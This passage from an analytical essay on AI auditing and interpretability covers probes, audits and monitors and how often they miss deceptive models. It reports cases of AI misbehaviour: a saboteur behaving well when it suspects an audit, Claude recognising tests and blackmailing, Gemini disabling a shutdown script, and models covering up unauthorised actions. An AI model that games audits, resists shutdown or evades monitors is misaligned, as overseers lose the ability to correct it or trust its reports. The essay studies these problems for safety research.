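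Claude's own writing is the closest thing to a known answer for checking the NLA. In the blackmail test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and the NLA indicated awareness less often than Claude stated it. The main reason seems to be that the 50 tokens examined, from a response of several thousand, usually missed the relevant passage. But even next to a statement of suspicion, the NLA text didn't mention it. A low rate of awareness in NLA text is therefore weak evidence that a model has no suspicions.

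Evaluation awareness also threatens the validity of the auditing games. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs, asked to release another model without permission, considered in its written reasoning whether the request was a test. It noted that if so, refusing would earn trust and could give it more freedom for sabotage later, and it refused. Treutlein and colleagues haven't yet run the game with saboteurs that behave well whenever they recognise an audit, so the detection rates measured so far are weak evidence of how often auditors would catch such models.

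### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that, in testing, an audit catches 90% of models with a dangerous hidden behaviour and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Suppose also that 1% of models are dangerous. The table compares the results for 10,000 models if detection stays at 90% in real use and if it falls to 50%.

| | 90% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 90 | 50 |
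| Dangerous models cleared | 10 | 50 |
| Safe models flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Safe models cleared | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 15% | 9% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 0.11% | 0.53% |

As with the monitor for misaligned thinking, most of the audit's alarms are false. Only about 15% are correct, even if the audit is as accurate as claimed. An alarm is still a reason to investigate, because a network that sets one off is about 15 times as likely to be dangerous as it was before the alarm.

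The fall in detection makes a cleared model about five times as likely to be dangerous. The developer would probably not notice, because the audit would flag 545 models instead of 585, and nobody would know that it had cleared an extra 40 dangerous models. The risk also depends on how common dangerous models are, which is unknown. If 20% of models were dangerous, the chance that a cleared one is dangerous would rise from 2.6% to 11.6%.

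Such a fall is possible even after a perfect test score. If an audit misses a fraction m of dangerous models, the chance that it catches 30 in a row is (1 − m)³⁰, which is about 4% for a miss rate of 10%. So an audit that catches all 30 could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. The sabotage game had only three saboteurs, and an audit that misses half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight.

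This calculation assumes that the 30 models are independent examples of the kind of model the developer will audit later, which planted models rarely are. The 56 models in AuditBench, for instance, have 14 behaviours between them and come from the same base model. If natural behaviours are harder to find than planted ones, testing on another thousand models of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal that difference. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. Developers could also record problems, such as the replies in Russian, that people found in real models by other means, and check how many each tool would have caught.

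## Whether a validated tool is enough without understanding

Developers have to decide whether to release a large model without a full account of how it works. If they have a tool for reading the model's internal states, and the tool has passed good independent tests, they may not need that account. The argument is short:

1. To decide what to do with a model, developers need justified beliefs about how it will behave.
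2. A tool that has passed independent tests gives them those beliefs, whether or not anyone understands the model.
3. Understanding the model is therefore optional.

Computational reliabilism holds that a good record can justify trust in an opaque computation, so anyone who accepts it already accepts something close to the second premise. Understanding is "optional" only in the sense that the decision doesn't require it. People may still want to understand networks for the same reason they want to understand black holes.

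Medicine offers some of the best support for this argument. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is yet sure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors had evidence that both drugs helped patients. London concluded that hospitals should choose AI systems for their tested accuracy, and shouldn't accept a less accurate system just because people can understand how it works.

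Relying on a convincing mechanism can even do harm. Heart attack patients who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The drugs did suppress them, but it took a large trial in 1989 to show that two of the drugs were killing people. Patients on those two drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

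### Where a track record stops

The opposing argument is that a record covers only failures that somebody has already seen or tested for. In ordinary use, a model will meet untested conditions and fail in some new ways. Someone who understands why the model behaves as it does could predict some of these failures. A validated tool therefore doesn't provide some of the beliefs that matter most in deciding whether to release the model.

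This objection applies only to the second premise. Its strength depends on how closely the new cases resemble the old ones. It is fairly weak for aspirin, since next year's patients will have much the same bodies as last year's.

Antibiotics are a closer comparison for AI. Bacteria that survive a drug multiply, so penicillin's early successes became a poor guide to what it would cure, even though the drug hadn't changed. As with the mercury thermometer in extreme cold, knowing the mechanism helps to predict where a tool that has worked well will stop working. Penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls, so a doctor who knows this can predict, without a trial, that it won't work on bacteria without one.

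### A probe and an unfamiliar kind of deception

Suppose researchers train a probe to detect lying, using thousands of false answers that a model gave when instructed to lie and thousands of honest answers. The probe detects 95% of the lies among answers held out of training. Later the model writes some software and a report on it. The report lists the nine tests that the software passed and omits the one that it failed. Every sentence in the report is true, but the reader is left believing that the software works.

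The 95% doesn't settle whether the probe will raise an alarm. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that probes need well-chosen data and detect correlations, which may not be causes. At least three things set the lies in this training set apart from the honest answers, and the probe could be responding to any of them:

| What the probe responds to | A lie from the test set | The misleading report | An actor's false line in a play |
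|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents its statement as false | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| The model is trying to mislead its reader | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| The prompt told the model to lie | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

The three accounts imply the same answer for every item in the test set, so even a perfect score wouldn't show which one is right. The score doesn't let an engineer predict what the probe will do with the misleading report, but knowing which account is right would.

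Someone who thinks validation is enough will reply that the researchers should add misleading reports to the test set. That is probably the quickest solution for a kind of deception that somebody has already thought of. Understanding helps with the kinds nobody has thought of yet. If the probe responds to statements that the model represents as false, it will miss any deception that uses only true statements, and an engineer who knows this can start listing such deceptions.

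The engineer needs to understand only what one direction in the activations represents, which is far less than knowing how the whole network works. Running the probe on plays and misleading reports would be a good start, because the three accounts predict different results for them. The engineer's understanding would then itself rest on a small record of tests.

Evidence on how real probes cope with new kinds of deception is limited. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of aims from December 2025, gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception. The company's interpretability team had also predicted that probes built from a few readable sparse autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary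 probes, but they mostly didn't. This weakens the case that readable features make probes robust, although a probe built from mislabelled features would give its users no real understanding.

If developers retrain a model in response to the probe's alarms, the new kind of deception makes up a larger share of what remains. Suppose that out of 1,000 deceptive answers, 800 are plain lies and 200 are misleading reports, and that the probe catches 95% of the lies and 10% of the reports, or 780 answers in all. If developers retrain the model until it no longer gives any of those 780, then 40 lies and 180 misleading reports remain. More than four in five of the remaining deceptions are then misleading reports, which the probe usually misses. Because the alarms have stopped, the developers may think the retraining succeeded.

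### Judging research by tasks

Google DeepMind announced that its interpretability team had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal involving future models. Success on a good proxy task would change the researchers' minds about whether they were getting closer to the goal.

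The team says it learned this from sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. At first it scored them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what reducing the error, short of eliminating it, allowed anyone to do. The researchers learned much more when they applied the autoencoders to specific tasks. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's representation of whether it has information about a person, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

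The statement's main example is an experiment at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. The misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than that pair of prompts, and nobody could explain in detail how the model recognised tests. Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough.

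It was enough to show that the 0% couldn't be trusted, which is very useful for a developer to know before a release. But it didn't establish that the true rate was 8%, because changing a model's activations can have side effects, as the statement acknowledges. Subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests at all, yet didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. A developer who validated the method by counting mentions of testing would have approved those directions too, and might have taken the resulting good behaviour as genuine. The heart drugs failed in a similar way, after doing well on a measure that stood in for survival.

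Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy might diverge from the real goal. This is good advice, but following it requires some idea of how the model works, so researchers who take a task-based approach still need understanding to choose the tasks.

The team doesn't deny this, and some of its proxy tasks test understanding. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions said "please let us shut you down". The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions came first. They predicted that it would comply if the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else, and it always complied after they made that change. They had learned enough about why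 the model resisted to predict what would stop it, without examining its activations.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that this way of choosing projects steers people away from deep science. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both can be right, since some people in a field can look for a theory while others work on next year's models. Google DeepMind also leaves room for curiosity, but aims to spend about two weeks on an idea before checking whether it is leading anywhere.

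### How reliable any method could be

A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can write whatever its overseers want to read, but faking its internal states would be much harder. Similarly, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers can now find jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) only by trial and error, but might be able to block them systematically if they could see inside the model.

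Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but argued in May 2025 that it probably won't lead to them without a major breakthrough. Researchers can find evidence that a network contains some mechanism for deceiving people, but it is very hard to show that it contains none, because they might have missed it. It isn't clear whether they would need to understand 90% of the network or 99.99% of it to be sure. Their tools also make errors. Nanda thinks people noticed the weaknesses of behavioural tests but didn't hold interpretability to the same standard.

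One reply is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. They would also need to be right about what they thought they understood, and current explanations of even small parts of networks fall well short of 99.9%.

Nanda would rather combine several imperfect checks that fail in different ways. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous models, and they miss them independently, only

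0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of dangerous models get past all three. That is 0.1%, roughly the level of safety that Nanda suggests "highly reliable" might mean. The calculation depends heavily on independence. If 2% of dangerous models can fool every check at once, perhaps because they recognise all the tests, then no number of checks of this kind will bring the figure below 2%.

This pessimism applies to validated tools as well as to understanding. It weakens one popular reason for pursuing full understanding, the hope of near-certainty, but it is no reason to think that a tool's track record could provide near-certainty instead.

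### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards work that will be useful sooner, partly because other ways of monitoring models are becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning internally, people who read only their output will miss more of it.

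The other pressure comes from investigators who want to know what models were "thinking" during real incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get, but translating activations into text is going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. This is a sensible use of a tool with a modest record. A monitor that catches half of what other safeguards miss is worth having, as long as nobody relaxes them because of it.

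A monitor's output is not enough for the investigations, however. Preventing the next incident requires knowing which features of the situation led the model to act as it did, and what it would have done without them. Anthropic has put less effort into understanding everything about a network, but it still needs to understand why particular failures happened.

### The case for deeper explanation

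In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts, a linguist at Stanford, defends the older ambition of understanding networks. For Potts, giving it up would be like studying epidemics while ignoring genetics, or designing tall buildings without modelling wind shear. Epidemiologists and engineers could make some progress that way, using records of past epidemics and collapses, but an engineer who wants to build a taller tower than any before needs a theory. Potts adds that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

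The comparison with biology is encouraging, but today's models are less self-contained than it suggests. They sample words at random and act over many steps using outside tools, which Google DeepMind lists among the reasons complete reverse-engineering looks so distant.

Potts admits that interpretability didn't yet have a success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term, but would also invest in interpretability in case those tests stopped working. They stopped working quite soon, for Sonnet 4.5, and looking inside the model did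 help, using a simple tool rather than a deep theory.

How realistic the ambition is depends partly on how readable networks are. Cammarata's claim that most neurons make sense as they are comes from the company Goodfire. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises its evidence:

- Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. (The model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its MLPs for each token.)
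- Most neurons had a single role, meaning one kind of context in which they were active and one reason for being active there.
- Automatically written descriptions of neurons predicted their behaviour.

Academic work gives the claim some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an explanation using MLP neurons can be as sparse as one using sparse autoencoder features.

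In reply, testingthewaters argues that these results depend on which texts the researchers examined. People want explanations mainly for surprising behaviour, and a neuron with one role on ordinary text may have another on text unlike anything in the training data. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, and prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn as it reads. It also proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does.

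This worry is worth taking seriously because some connections in a network may matter only on unusual inputs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes strong connections between parts of a network that are never active together on ordinary data. These connections seem to be by-products of packing many features into a small space. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many of the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. An explanation can leave out such connections and still be accurate on familiar text. But a strange enough prompt might activate both ends of one, and the model would then do something the explanation didn't account for.

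If researchers have checked an explanation only on familiar text, they don't know whether it holds elsewhere, and a track record can have the same weakness. But researchers can use an explanation to derive specific predictions about unfamiliar cases and test them, which they can't do with a track record.

### What outside reviewers made of the evidence

In August 2026, Anthropic assessed the danger from its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the particular training that the current models received, and an assessment of the models themselves. The first two are track records from other models. The third relies on some understanding of how training shapes a model, and the fourth on whether the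 assessment would have found any problem that existed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that misalignment gets the most formal treatment of the three kinds of risk that Anthropic covers.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that the public version leaves out also made them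 think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact it. The company made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers didn't test the tools themselves, so they could judge only whether the written evidence would justify trusting the tools.

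Validating a tool is hard without agreed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmarks. An earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6 by METR (2026) based some of its confidence on weeks of use without a major incident. This is useful evidence against failures that show up quickly, but it is almost no evidence that a model will keep behaving well once it has a reason not to.

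METR agreed with Anthropic in October mainly because the models seemed unable to carry out a catastrophic plan. This reason requires no detailed understanding of the models and little trust in tools that read their internal states, since a model without that ability is safe in that respect whatever it is thinking. Developers still have to make sure that a model isn't hiding its abilities, and they lose this reassurance as models become more capable. They would then have to rely more on the methods that the reviewers doubted.
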